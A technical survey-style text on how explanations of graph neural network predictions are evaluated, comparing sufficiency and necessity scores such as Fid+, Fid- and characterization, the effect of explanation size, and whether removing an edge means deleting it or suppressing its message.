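NSEG was far ahead of CF² on BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid, and slightly behind on Tree-Cycles. On Tree-Cycles, NSEG's soft masks had a harmonic mean of 100%, which fell to 39% after thresholding. Deleting the thresholded explanations changed only 25% of the predictions. CF² did much worse here than in its developers' experiments, where it scored 90% on Tree-Cycles, but the two teams explained different trained networks.

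On Mutagenicity, NSEG scored 98.6% and CF² 97.9%. Cai and colleagues do not report explanation sizes with these scores, and NSEG's size penalty on this dataset was only 0.0001 per bond. Keeping all 31 bonds of an average molecule would add a penalty of about 0.003, while the bound can reach 1. In one illustrated molecule, the explanation is a nitro group with its benzene ring, but the scores would also be high if many of the other explanations covered most of their molecules.

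GNNExplainer scored highest on MSRC_21, a set of graphs made from images, with 92.6% against NSEG's 78.8%, even though GNNExplainer searches only for sufficient explanations. In the example shown, its explanation includes background regions that NSEG leaves out. Keeping more of the graph may have helped it pass both tests.

Deng and Shen argue that self-explainable networks predict less accurately than ordinary ones because their explanations are not both sufficient and necessary, so they train such a network for both. They report average gains over earlier methods of 3.5% in accuracy and 13.1% in fidelity. However, they train for necessity by deleting edges from the explanation, so these gains do not show that deleting the explanation from the full graph changes the prediction.

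### Does a high joint score mean the right edges?

Most real datasets have no annotated explanations, so it would be useful if the harmonic mean could replace agreement with an annotation as a measure of explanation quality. Tan and colleagues claim that it can. On each of their three annotated datasets, they ranked the four explainers by harmonic mean and again by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The two rankings were identical on all three datasets.

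Their published scores do give these rankings, but four methods are very few. There are only 24 ways to order them, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly about 4% of the time. The three datasets share the same four methods and are not independent tests, so three matches are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be. On BA-Shapes, second and third place were only half a percentage point apart in harmonic mean (56.45% and 55.91%). If they had swapped, Kendall's rank correlation would have fallen from 1 to 0.67. When Tan and colleagues used accuracy instead of F1, the correlation was that low on two of the three datasets.

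The results in the table above don't show the same agreement. Kendall's correlation compares the methods in pairs, and four methods make six pairs. On BA-Shapes, the harmonic mean and the overlap put five of the six pairs in the same order, for a correlation of 0.67. On Tree-Grid they agree on three pairs, which gives a correlation of zero. On Tree-Cycles they agree on one, which gives −0.67. There, PGExplainer had the highest overlap with the rings but the lowest harmonic mean of the four methods.

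The comparison is imperfect because the overlap depends on how a method ranks the edges, while the harmonic mean depends on which edges score above 0.5. A method can rank the ring's edges first and still score some of them below 0.5, or score other edges above it. But a user without annotations would face the same problem, and could not infer from a high harmonic mean that the explainer had found the planted pattern.

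### Factual explanations under the necessity test

An explanation that passes one test often fails the other unless the explainer searched for edges that pass both. In the experiment described earlier, Kosan and colleagues deleted the 1 to 10 highest-ranked edges of factual explanations from graphs in six datasets, and few predictions changed.

The share of changed predictions was lowest for proteins and for IMDB-B, a set of networks of actors who appeared in films together. These graphs are large, so ten edges make up only about a seventh of the average protein graph and a tenth of the average actor network, compared with about a third of the average Mutagenicity molecule. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the 15-edge explanations were nearly half of each molecule, which may be one reason why deleting the edges GNNExplainer selected changed 72% of the predictions.

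Kosan and colleagues also trained new networks on the graphs that remained after deleting the explanations, and these were often almost as accurate as the originals. When ten edges chosen by SubgraphX were deleted, for example, the new network had 99% of the original accuracy on Mutagenicity and 92% on NCI1, a set of molecules tested against lung cancer, although Kosan and colleagues warn that their SubgraphX results are noisy. A new network can learn from clues that the original did not use, so these results do not establish their conclusion that explainers "hardly capture the real cause" of the predictions. The experiment is better evidence that the data contain several clues to the same label.

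The same study tested CF² with α set to 0, which should make it search only for edges to remove. CF² changed 24% of predictions on Tree-Cycles, compared with 50% for CF-GNNExplainer, and 1% on Tree-Grid, compared with 91%. It changed more than CF-GNNExplainer only on BA-Shapes (75% against 63%). Kosan and colleagues suggest that the size penalty dominates the loss, so α has little influence. But a dominant size penalty should have made the explanations smaller, and CF² returned larger ones than CF-GNNExplainer on all three datasets (e.g. 4.6 edges against 1.0 on Tree-Cycles). The final threshold could also be responsible, since CF², unlike CF-GNNExplainer, doesn't check the hard-masked graph at every step of its search.

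### What the smallest joint set contains

Even a perfect search for the smallest set of edges that passes both tests can return an odd explanation. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if edges a and b are both present, or if edge c is present. On the full graph, {a, b} and {c} are each sufficient for the "yes".

| Explanation R | Keep only R | Delete R |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | yes | yes |
| {a, b} | yes | yes |
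| {a, c} | yes | no |
| {b, c} | yes | no |
| {a, b, c} | yes | no |

Neither reason passes the necessity test, because deleting one leaves the other. The smallest sets that pass both tests are {a, c} and {b, c}. Each contains all of one reason and half of the other. A user who saw a and c in bold might think they work together, but c is enough by itself, and a does nothing without b, which is missing from the drawing.

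Under any monotone rule, a set of edges preserves a "yes" when kept and changes it when deleted if and only if the set contains one complete sufficient combination and at least one edge from each of the others. For example, a molecule might have two separate nitro-on-benzene structures, either of which is enough for a "mutagenic" prediction. The smallest set that preserves the prediction when kept has nine bonds, and the smallest set that changes it when deleted has two, one from each structure. The smallest set that passes both tests has ten bonds, all nine from one structure and one from the other.

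The size penalty causes this fragment. Without the penalty, the search could return both structures in full, which would be easier to understand, but it could also return the whole molecule. Kosan and colleagues found a similar conflict when they discussed one molecule's counterfactuals with chemists. RCExplainer deleted one bond, and CF² deleted three, which removed the whole nitro group. RCExplainer's answer was better by size, but the chemists preferred deleting the complete group.

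The choice between {a, c} and {b, c} is arbitrary and may depend on where the search starts. Kosan and colleagues saw this kind of instability when they ran GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity from different random starting points. Two ten-edge explanations of the same prediction typically shared only about six edges, although they preserved predictions about equally well. Listing {a, b} and {c} as separate reasons would avoid the arbitrary choice and show the user the whole rule, but finding every reason takes a much longer search.

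A set that passes both tests can also leave out an edge that the prediction depends on. Under the earlier rule a AND (c OR NOT b), the smallest joint explanation is {a}, but deleting only c from the full graph also changes the prediction. Neither test detects this, because the sufficiency test deletes b along with c, and the necessity test keeps both.

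## Do the common necessity and sufficiency scores agree?

The common scores can disagree sharply, even about a single explanation. PN and PS, the pass rates from the previous section, measure only whether the predicted class changes. Many papers instead report Fid+ and Fid- (short for "fidelity"), which can also measure how much the predicted probability changes. Fid+ is the change in the network's output after deleting R, and Fid- is the change after deleting everything except R. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid-.

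The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, whose authors include SubgraphX's developers Yuan and Yu, gives formulas that many later papers adapt. Let p(S) be the probability of the original class when the network receives only the edges in S. For N graphs, the probability versions are

$$\mathrm{Fid}{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus R_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(G_i) - p(R_i)\big]$$

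Suppose a network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 for an intact molecule, 0.40 after we delete R, and 0.85 when we keep only R. Then Fid+ is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and Fid- is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

The label versions of Fid+ and Fid- replace each probability with 1 if the network predicts the class and 0 if it does not. If the class is the network's original prediction, this Fid+ equals PN, and this Fid- equals 1 − PS. With two classes, our molecule gets a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid- of 0, the best possible values.

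*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for evaluating explainers, combines the two numbers into a characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-:

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}{+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \mathrm{Fid}{-}}}$$

With equal weights, our molecule scores 2 × 0.50 × 0.95 / (0.50 + 0.95), or about 0.66. With the label versions, it scores 1. If deleting R had left the probability at 0.51 instead of 0.40, the first score would fall only to 0.55, but the second would fall to 0 because the prediction would no longer change.

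The probability version also depends on the network's original confidence. Fid+ cannot exceed the original probability, so unless keeping only R raises the probability, the characterization score cannot exceed 0.75 for a prediction made with 60% confidence, or 0.95 for one made with 90% confidence. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* therefore warns that scores based on a network's raw outputs are unreliable for comparing explanations of different networks.

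### Signs and names

Papers also differ in what they count as a change. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compares predictions with the true label rather than with the network's original prediction, and takes the absolute value of each difference. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 molecules correctly, and deleting the explanations makes 30 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong ones correct. Forty predictions changed, so PN is 40%. The signed formula with true labels gives a Fid+ of 20%, because it measures the fall in accuracy. Taking absolute values gives 40% again. The network's own prediction is the better reference for judging faithfulness, since an explanation should also account for the network's mistakes.

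Using signed or absolute differences also matters for the probability version. In the 2020 survey's experiments, SubgraphX had a Fid- of −0.11 on a set of tweets, meaning that keeping only its explanations raised the predicted probability on average. This is better than zero under the signed formula, but the absolute formula treats rises and falls alike, so it gives a discrepancy of at least 0.11. Signed differences can also cancel out, so a rise of 0.3 for one graph and a fall of 0.3 for another average to zero.

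Some papers swap the names of the two scores. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* also calls fidelity+ "sufficiency", though most papers associate it with necessity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes fidelity+ as adding the highest-scoring features to an empty input, and fidelity- as removing edges in order of importance.

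*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) contains a similar reversal with more serious consequences. Its equation for Fid+ measures how often the prediction changes when the network receives only the explanation, and its equation for Fid- measures how often the prediction changes when the explanation is removed. The paper then uses the usual characterization formula, which is designed for the opposite definitions. Taken literally, the equations give the lowest score to an explanation that passes both tests and the highest score to a set of edges that fails both. This may be a slip in the write-up, because a sentence just before the equations describes Fidelity+ in the usual way, and the paper's main results use a different score.

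Two other papers deliberately change the scores. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) defines fid- as one minus the absolute change, so that higher is better for both scores. It also adds 0.01 to each score in the harmonic mean to avoid dividing by zero. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) subtracts Fid- from Fid+. The table applies each set of definitions to our molecule, using probabilities throughout.

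| Definitions | Score for deleting R | Score for keeping only R | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GraphFramEx* | Fid+ = 0.50 | Fid- = 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta | fid+ = 0.50 | fid- = 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fid+ = 0.50 | Fid- = 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, as printed | Fid- = 0.50 | Fid+ = 0.05 | 0.09 |

In Chen and colleagues' score, the original probability cancels out:

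$$\big[p(G) - p(G \setminus R)\big] - \big[p(G) - p(R)\big] = p(R) - p(G \setminus R)$$

An explanation might give "mutagenic" a probability of 0.50 on its own, while the rest of the molecule gives it 0.05. That explanation would therefore also score 0.45, even though keeping only the explanation lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50.

### A common template

Most of these differences come down to two choices. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues write the scores in a common template:

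$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

The first choice is d, which measures how much the outputs for G and the edited graph G′ differ. The second is the distribution of edited graphs, which is p_R for sufficiency, where every graph keeps all of R, and p_C for necessity, where every graph keeps all of the complement. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over graphs drawn from the chosen distribution. The table shows how the familiar scores fit the template when the explanation is a hard mask over edges.

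| Score | Measure of change | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| PS | whether the class changes | delete all of C |
| Fid- | probability of the predicted class | delete all of C |
| Randomised Fid- | probability of the predicted class | delete a random part of C |
| PN | whether the class changes | delete all of R |
| Fid+ | probability of the predicted class | delete all of R |
| Randomised Fid+ | probability of the predicted class | delete a random part of R |

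Researchers introduced the randomised scores to keep the edited graphs closer to the network's training graphs. The template also covers unfaithfulness, a score that sets the node features outside the explanation to zero and compares the probabilities of all the classes.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing the edits can move a score across its entire range. Suppose R has a perfect sufficiency score because none of the edits used affects the output. If some other graph containing R gives a completely different output, a second score that uses only that graph will give R the worst possible value.

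Sufficiency scores can give opposite results for the same explanation, as the earlier rule a AND (c OR NOT b) shows. For the explanation {a}, Fid- deletes b and c together and the answer stays "yes", so the label version of Fid- is 0, the best possible value. Deleting only c changes the answer to "no", so a score that does this is 1, the worst possible value. Necessity scores can disagree just as much. Under the rule "a OR b", deleting both edges in the explanation {a, b} changes the answer, but deleting one randomly chosen edge never does.

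The proof shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. For example, an explanation that contains a prime implicant explanation gets a perfect value from every sufficiency score that only deletes edges and checks only the predicted label.

Changing d while keeping the same edits usually matters less. Two measures that compare all the class probabilities always agree on whether an explanation is perfectly sufficient, because both are zero only when nothing has changed. But Fid- depends only on the predicted class. If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, Fid- is zero even though the second and third classes have swapped places. That would matter to someone who uses the ranking of the classes, but not to someone who uses only the top class.

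A bank that has to certify its explanations of loan decisions could choose the edits that make those explanations look most faithful. Azzolin and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who reports a faithfulness score must also disclose the edits and the measure of change used to compute it.

### Changing the edits in practice

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether the choice of edits affects real comparisons. They used Motif2, a set of artificial graphs in which the network must identify the small pattern, such as a house or a five-node ring, attached to a larger base. They scored the explanations from three self-explainable networks, LECI, GSAT and CIGA.

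Azzolin and colleagues tested two sets of edits. The first allowed replacing the complement with that of another graph or deleting random edges from it. The second allowed only deleting a fixed number of random edges. They used both sets on graphs like those in training and on graphs with a kind of base not seen in training. The table gives the sufficiency scores as percentages, where higher is better, and their spread over five random seeds.

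| Network | Familiar bases, replace or delete | Familiar bases, delete only | New bases, replace or delete | New bases, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

On familiar bases, LECI ranks first with one set of edits and GSAT with the other. On new bases, CIGA and LECI swap ranks when the edits change. These leads are all small compared with the variation between seeds, so the swaps are weak evidence that the choice of edits changes which network is really better. CIGA's rise from last on familiar bases to first on new ones is larger, but that comparison changes the graphs as well as the edits. On the paper's other two datasets, one artificial and one made from images of digits, switching edits never changed the order.

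The effect on the scores themselves is more consistent. In all 18 comparisons across the three datasets, the same network scored 1 to 15 points higher when the edits could only delete edges. CIGA had the largest gap, with its score rising from 55 to 70 on the other artificial dataset. A reader who found these two scores in separate papers might think that one network had much more faithful explanations, when only the test had changed.

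### Irrelevant edges can be free

Fid+, PN and randomised Fid+ have a more specific weakness, which is that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation does not lower them. Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one layer and classifies the first node of a line:

$$u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow u_3 \leftarrow \cdots \leftarrow u_n$$

With one layer, u₁ receives messages only from u₂, so the ideal explanation is the single edge between them. A poor explanation might list every edge in the line. Deleting the edges in either explanation leaves u₁ with no incoming messages, so the network gives the same output for u₁, and the two explanations get identical Fid+ and PN scores.

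Fid- is zero for both explanations because keeping either one preserves the only message that matters. The characterization score depends only on Fid+ and Fid-, so it is also the same for the one-edge explanation as for the hundred-edge one.

Randomised Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation independently with some fixed probability, for example 30%. The edge from u₂ then disappears 30% of the time, however many other edges the explanation lists. More generally, if an explanation contains r relevant edges and the score keeps each edge with probability κ, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is

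$$1 - \kappa^{r}$$

With three relevant edges and κ = 0.7, this is about 66%, and the number of irrelevant edges does not appear in the formula. (The printed proof has m as the exponent, which is the paper's symbol for the number of edges in the whole graph, but the argument requires r.)

The result is exact only for edges that have no effect on the prediction. When a network classifies a whole graph, almost every edge carries messages that reach the output, so adding an edge to the explanation can change Fid+ slightly. Fid+ often increases, because deleting more of the graph tends to change the prediction more.

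### Deleting a fixed number of edges

Azzolin and colleagues propose a necessity score that deletes exactly b edges, chosen at random from the explanation. Adding irrelevant edges to the explanation therefore makes the relevant ones less likely to be deleted. If b is 1 and only one edge is relevant, a two-edge explanation loses that edge half the time, while a ten-edge explanation loses it a tenth of the time.

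This works only if b does not grow with the explanation. Suppose five edges are relevant, and compare a budget of 10% of the explanation's edges with a budget of one edge:

| Edges in the explanation | Chance of hitting a relevant edge, 10% budget | Chance of hitting a relevant edge, one-edge budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 45% | 25% |
| 40 | 43% | 12.5% |

With the proportional budget, the larger explanation gets more deletions, which almost offset the dilution. In a simulation with up to 60 irrelevant edges, Azzolin and colleagues also found that the chance stayed roughly constant for budgets of 10%, 30% and 50%, except over short ranges where rounding kept the budget at the same whole number.

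The budget should not depend on the size of the individual graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the budget is 10% of the graph's edges. In a graph with 10 edges, the score deletes one edge from the explanation and removes the relevant one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both and always removes the relevant one, although the explanation is the same. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the budget b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

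The comparison of the two approaches uses GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping first the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. Both scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised Fid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Fixed-budget necessity | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Tripling the explanation's size hardly affected randomised Fid+ but lowered the fixed-budget score by 20 points. The number of deletions explains much of this difference. Randomised Fid+ deleted each explanation edge with 30% probability, while the fixed budget was 30% of the edges in the average graph. If the average graph had 100 edges, randomised Fid+ would delete about 9 of the 30 edges in the smaller explanation and 27 of the 90 in the larger one. The fixed-budget score would delete 30 edges each time, which is all of the smaller explanation but only a third of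 the larger one. So the gap between 18 and 54 mostly reflects how many edges each score deletes.

As explanations grew, randomised Fid+ stayed level or rose, while the fixed-budget score tended to fall. The pattern was similar with budgets of 3%, 5% and 10%, for both GSAT and LECI, and on both Motif2 and a set of molecules.

The fixed-budget score can also mislead when edges within the explanation are redundant. Under the rule "a OR b", the explanation {a, b} scores zero with a budget of one edge, because the remaining edge always preserves the "yes". Fid+ deletes both edges, so it correctly detects that the prediction depends on having at least one of them. A low fixed-budget score can therefore mean that the explanation contains irrelevant edges, or that it contains several edges that can substitute for each other. Computing Fid+ as well helps to distinguish these cases, since an explanation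 of only irrelevant edges would score badly on both.

### Explanation size

The usual Fid+ and Fid- both tend to improve as an explanation grows, because deleting a larger R removes more of the graph and keeping it leaves out less. *FlowX* (2022), which introduces an explainer based on the paths that messages take, notes that explanations with fewer edges tend to have lower Fid+ and higher Fid-. The largest possible explanation is the whole graph. If the network in our first example gave "mutagenic" a probability of 0.10 for the same atoms with no bonds, the whole molecule would have a Fid+ of 0.80, a Fid- of 0 and a characterization score of 0.89. That is higher than the 0.66 of the explanation we started with, even though an explanation that includes every bond is useless to a chemist.

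Azzolin and colleagues, by contrast, expect larger explanations to have lower necessity. Both expectations are right for their respective scores. Fid+ removes the whole explanation, so adding edges to the explanation means more of the graph is removed. The score Azzolin and colleagues discuss removes a fixed number of edges, which make up a smaller share of a larger explanation.

Because of this dependence on size, the 2020 survey recommends comparing explainers at the same sparsity, which is the share of edges left out of the explanation. It also reports scores for random explanations. The table shows some of its results for explanations that keep 30% of the graph, on the blood–brain barrier molecules (BBBP) and on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain a house-shaped motif or a five-node ring.

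| Explainer | BBBP: Fid+ | BBBP: Fid- | BA-2Motifs: Fid+ | BA-2Motifs: Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| SubgraphX | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| PGExplainer | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A Fid+ of 0.50 would be the best BBBP result in the table, but on BA-2Motifs random edges score about that much. A score therefore means little without a random baseline for the same network, dataset and size.

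Even when explanations are matched in size, Fid+ and Fid- can rank an explainer very differently. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer had the best Fid- of the seven explainers in the survey and the second-worst Fid+, far below random. Its explanations alone nearly preserved the predicted probability, but so did the rest of the graph. An OR rule would produce this pattern, though we cannot tell from these averages whether the network had learned one.

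The task can still differ in difficulty between graphs when explanations keep the same share of edges. If the network relies on a six-edge ring, an explanation that keeps 30% of a 20-edge graph has room for exactly the ring. In a 100-edge graph, it has room for 24 other edges as well. In most real data, the size of the relevant pattern is unknown, so no single percentage is obviously right.

Plotting a curve over many sizes avoids having to choose one. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta capped the number of edges at several values and compared their explainer with SubgraphX at each. On BA-2Motifs, their method had the higher combined fidelity only at the larger caps, so a study that tested a single size could have found either method better, depending on the size.

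Averaging scores over several explanation sizes can hide a mismatch in size between the explanations being compared. Chen and colleagues average their score over explanations that keep 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the graph, and their own method, SeeExplainer, comes first on all ten datasets. But SeeExplainer sets its own explanation size and returns the same explanation at every setting, while the competing explainers have to shrink theirs to as little as a tenth of the graph. The paper doesn't report how large SeeExplainer's explanations are. Azzolin and colleagues' main experiments have a milder version of this problem. For each network they report the best faithfulness score among explanations that keep 30%, 60% or 90% of the edges, so two networks with equal scores may have explanations of very different sizes.

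*Measuring What Matters* combines a curve with a random baseline in a score called Pertinence. It deletes edges one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and records the network's output after each deletion. It then repeats this in a random order and calculates the share of steps at which the explainer's order gives the lower output. If the explainer's order gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 after one, two and three deletions, and a random order gives 0.8, 0.55 and 0.5, the explainer's output is lower at two of the three steps, for a score of 0.67. The final score is the average over many random orders.

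The study computed about two million explanations with eight explainers on ten tasks. Several widely used methods did poorly on Pertinence, although most gave consistent explanations across repeated runs. Pertinence measures how often an explainer beats a random order but not by how much, and its curve ends once the prediction changes or after 100 deletions. It deletes only the top-ranked edges, so a high score does not show that those edges would be sufficient on their own.

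## What does it mean to remove an edge inside the network?

Every score so far requires someone to remove edges and run the network again. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that there are two ways to do this:

- Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph. The network then recomputes everything that depends on which edges exist, such as each node's number of neighbours.
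- Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph but sets the message it carries to zero. Neighbour counts and similar quantities stay as they were.

Structural deletion and suppression can move the output in opposite directions. Suppose a node averages its incoming messages, which are 3, 3 and 6, to get 4, and we remove the first two edges. Under structural deletion, only the 6 is left, so the average rises to 6. Under suppression, the node still averages three messages, which are now 0, 0 and 6, so the average falls to 2. If the network outputs "yes" when the average is above 3, these two edges pass the necessity test under suppression but not under structural deletion.

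Both results are valid. Structural deletion gives the network's prediction for a graph that never had the two edges, while suppression gives its output when the node still has three neighbours but receives nothing from two of them.

### Three kinds of layer

How much the choice matters depends on how a layer combines its messages. Di Mauro and colleagues study three common designs. In the formulas below, h_v is the current vector of node v, h′_v is its next vector, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, W and W′ are learned weights, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

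The graph isomorphism network (GIN) comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* It adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the result through a small ordinary neural network (MLP):

$$h'_v = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

The number ε sets how much the node's own vector counts. Xu and colleagues prefer a sum to an average because the average would be the same whether a node had one neighbour or ten neighbours with that same vector.

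The graph convolutional network (GCN) comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends of the edge:

$$h'_v = \phi\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W h_u\Big)$$

Here d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because each node also sends a message to itself. The scaling helps the network handle graphs where some nodes have far more neighbours than others.

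GATv2 is an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, designed it to fix a flaw in the original graph attention network, which ranks neighbours in the same order whichever node is receiving the messages. GATv2 gives each neighbour a score e and then converts the scores into weights α that add up to 1:

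$$e_{vu} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_v \,\Vert\, h_u]\big), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w \in N(v)} \exp(e_{vw})}, \qquad h'_v = \phi\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu} W' h_u\Big)$$

The vector a is learned, the double bar joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers.

In a GCN, removing an edge changes the scaling of other messages. The table shows the result of applying one GCN layer, without W and φ to keep the arithmetic simple, to the chain A–B–C with features 1, 2 and 3.

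| Node | Full graph | B–C deleted | B–C suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| B | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| C | 2.32 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Deleting B–C raises C's number, while suppressing it lowers C's number. Deletion leaves C with no neighbours, so its message to itself counts in full instead of by half. Deletion also changes A's number after a single layer, although B–C does not touch A. B now has fewer neighbours, so its message to A is scaled by 0.50 instead of 0.41.

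Attention weights shift in a similar way. If a node's three neighbours have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, deleting the third edge raises the other two weights to 1/2 each, while suppressing the third message leaves them at 1/4.

### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and suppression give the same output, whatever the graph and whichever edges we remove, if every layer meets two conditions:

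- Adding a zero message never changes the combined message. A sum meets this condition. An average does not, because the zero still counts towards the number of messages.
- The coefficient that multiplies a surviving message does not depend on which other edges exist.

The final prediction must also depend only on the nodes' final vectors, as it does when the network sums them.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Both runs start with the same node features. If every node has the same vector in both runs before a layer, the surviving messages are also the same, and by the second condition so are their coefficients. The suppressed run also has some zero messages, but by the first condition these do not affect the result. Every node therefore has the same vector in both runs after that layer.

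GIN meets both conditions because it sums its messages with a coefficient of 1 each. GCN and GATv2 also sum their messages, so they meet the first condition, but they fail the second because GCN's coefficients depend on the number of neighbours and GATv2's depend on the other neighbours' scores. The three-node network in earlier sections adds its messages without scaling them, so all the results for it hold under either intervention.

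To check that violations have an effect, Di Mauro and colleagues built networks with random weights and tried every possible set of removals on a small graph. The table shows the largest difference they found in the network's raw output score between the two interventions. GraphSAGE, another common design, can use either a sum or an average.

| Layer | Ignores zero messages | Fixed coefficients | Largest difference |
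|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, average | no | yes | 0.41 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.61 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.72 |

A layer can fail both conditions and still give the same output under both interventions. For example, a layer might multiply each message by the node's number of incoming edges and then average the results, which gives the sum of the messages.

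When a layer sums its messages, the first-layer difference between structural deletion and suppression comes entirely from the edges that remain. The averaging node computes a sum in which each message has a coefficient of 1/3. The surviving message, 6, has a coefficient of 1 after structural deletion but still 1/3 after suppression, so the results are 6 and 2, a difference of (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4. Larger changes in the coefficients do not always produce a larger difference, because their effects on positive and negative messages can cancel out.

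### What explainers and software do

Every explainer that removes or masks edges involves this choice, and the software often makes it for the user. CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic et al.) uses structural deletion. It recomputes the neighbour counts after each removal but keeps the message each node sends to itself.

PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for building GNNs, uses suppression. In its *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, the explanation step multiplies each finished message by the edge's mask value and leaves a node's message to itself unchanged. The library's fidelity function also suppresses messages, using the mask for one of Fid+ and Fid- and 1 minus the mask for the other. In both cases, Debian's copy of *explainer.py* passes the complete list of edges to the network, so neighbour counts do not change. Comparing this library's GNNExplainer with CF-GNNExplainer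 on a GCN therefore changes both the method of removal and the goal, since GNNExplainer suppresses messages to preserve the prediction and CF-GNNExplainer deletes edges to change it.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) contains an argument for suppression. A network trained on graphs whose nodes have many neighbours may become unstable when a node has only a few. An edge can then matter just because it adds to the neighbour count, even though the network doesn't use its message. The paper's explainer, GraphMask, keeps every edge and replaces unneeded messages with a learned vector instead of zero, which amounts to a third kind of removal.

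Another argument for suppression is weaker. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) masks messages but takes neighbour counts from the unmasked graph. According to the paper, this is why the masked network reproduces the original output exactly when every mask value is 1. But recomputed counts would give the same result, since a mask of ones removes nothing.

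Some evaluations pass the mask to the network as edge weights, and the effect then depends on how the layer uses them. *GInX-Eval* describes how GINE, a variant of GIN that also uses edge features, transforms the weight and adds it to the neighbour's vector. An edge with a weight of zero can therefore still pass a message.

### The crossed experiment

An explainer removes edges to build its ranking, and an evaluator removes edges to score that ranking. The two may use different interventions. Di Mauro and colleagues tested all four combinations on nine graph-classification datasets, of which four were artificial, four contained molecules and one contained online discussions. They trained GIN and GCN networks on all nine datasets and GATv2 networks on four. For each of these 22 pairings of dataset and design, they trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers.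 They then explained up to 50 test graphs per network:

1. They ranked the edges with Integrated Gradients, which attaches a dial to every edge, turns all the dials from 0 to 1, and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. In the structural version, the dial acts before the network computes neighbour counts or attention weights. In the suppression version, it multiplies the finished message.
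2. They removed the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each ranking, first by structural deletion and then by suppression.
3. They recorded how far the raw score of the originally predicted class fell, and computed the area under this curve. A larger area means a larger drop.

For the GIN networks, one ranking's lead over the other was the same however the evaluator removed the edges, as the theory predicts. Their scores under the two interventions never differed by more than 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error.

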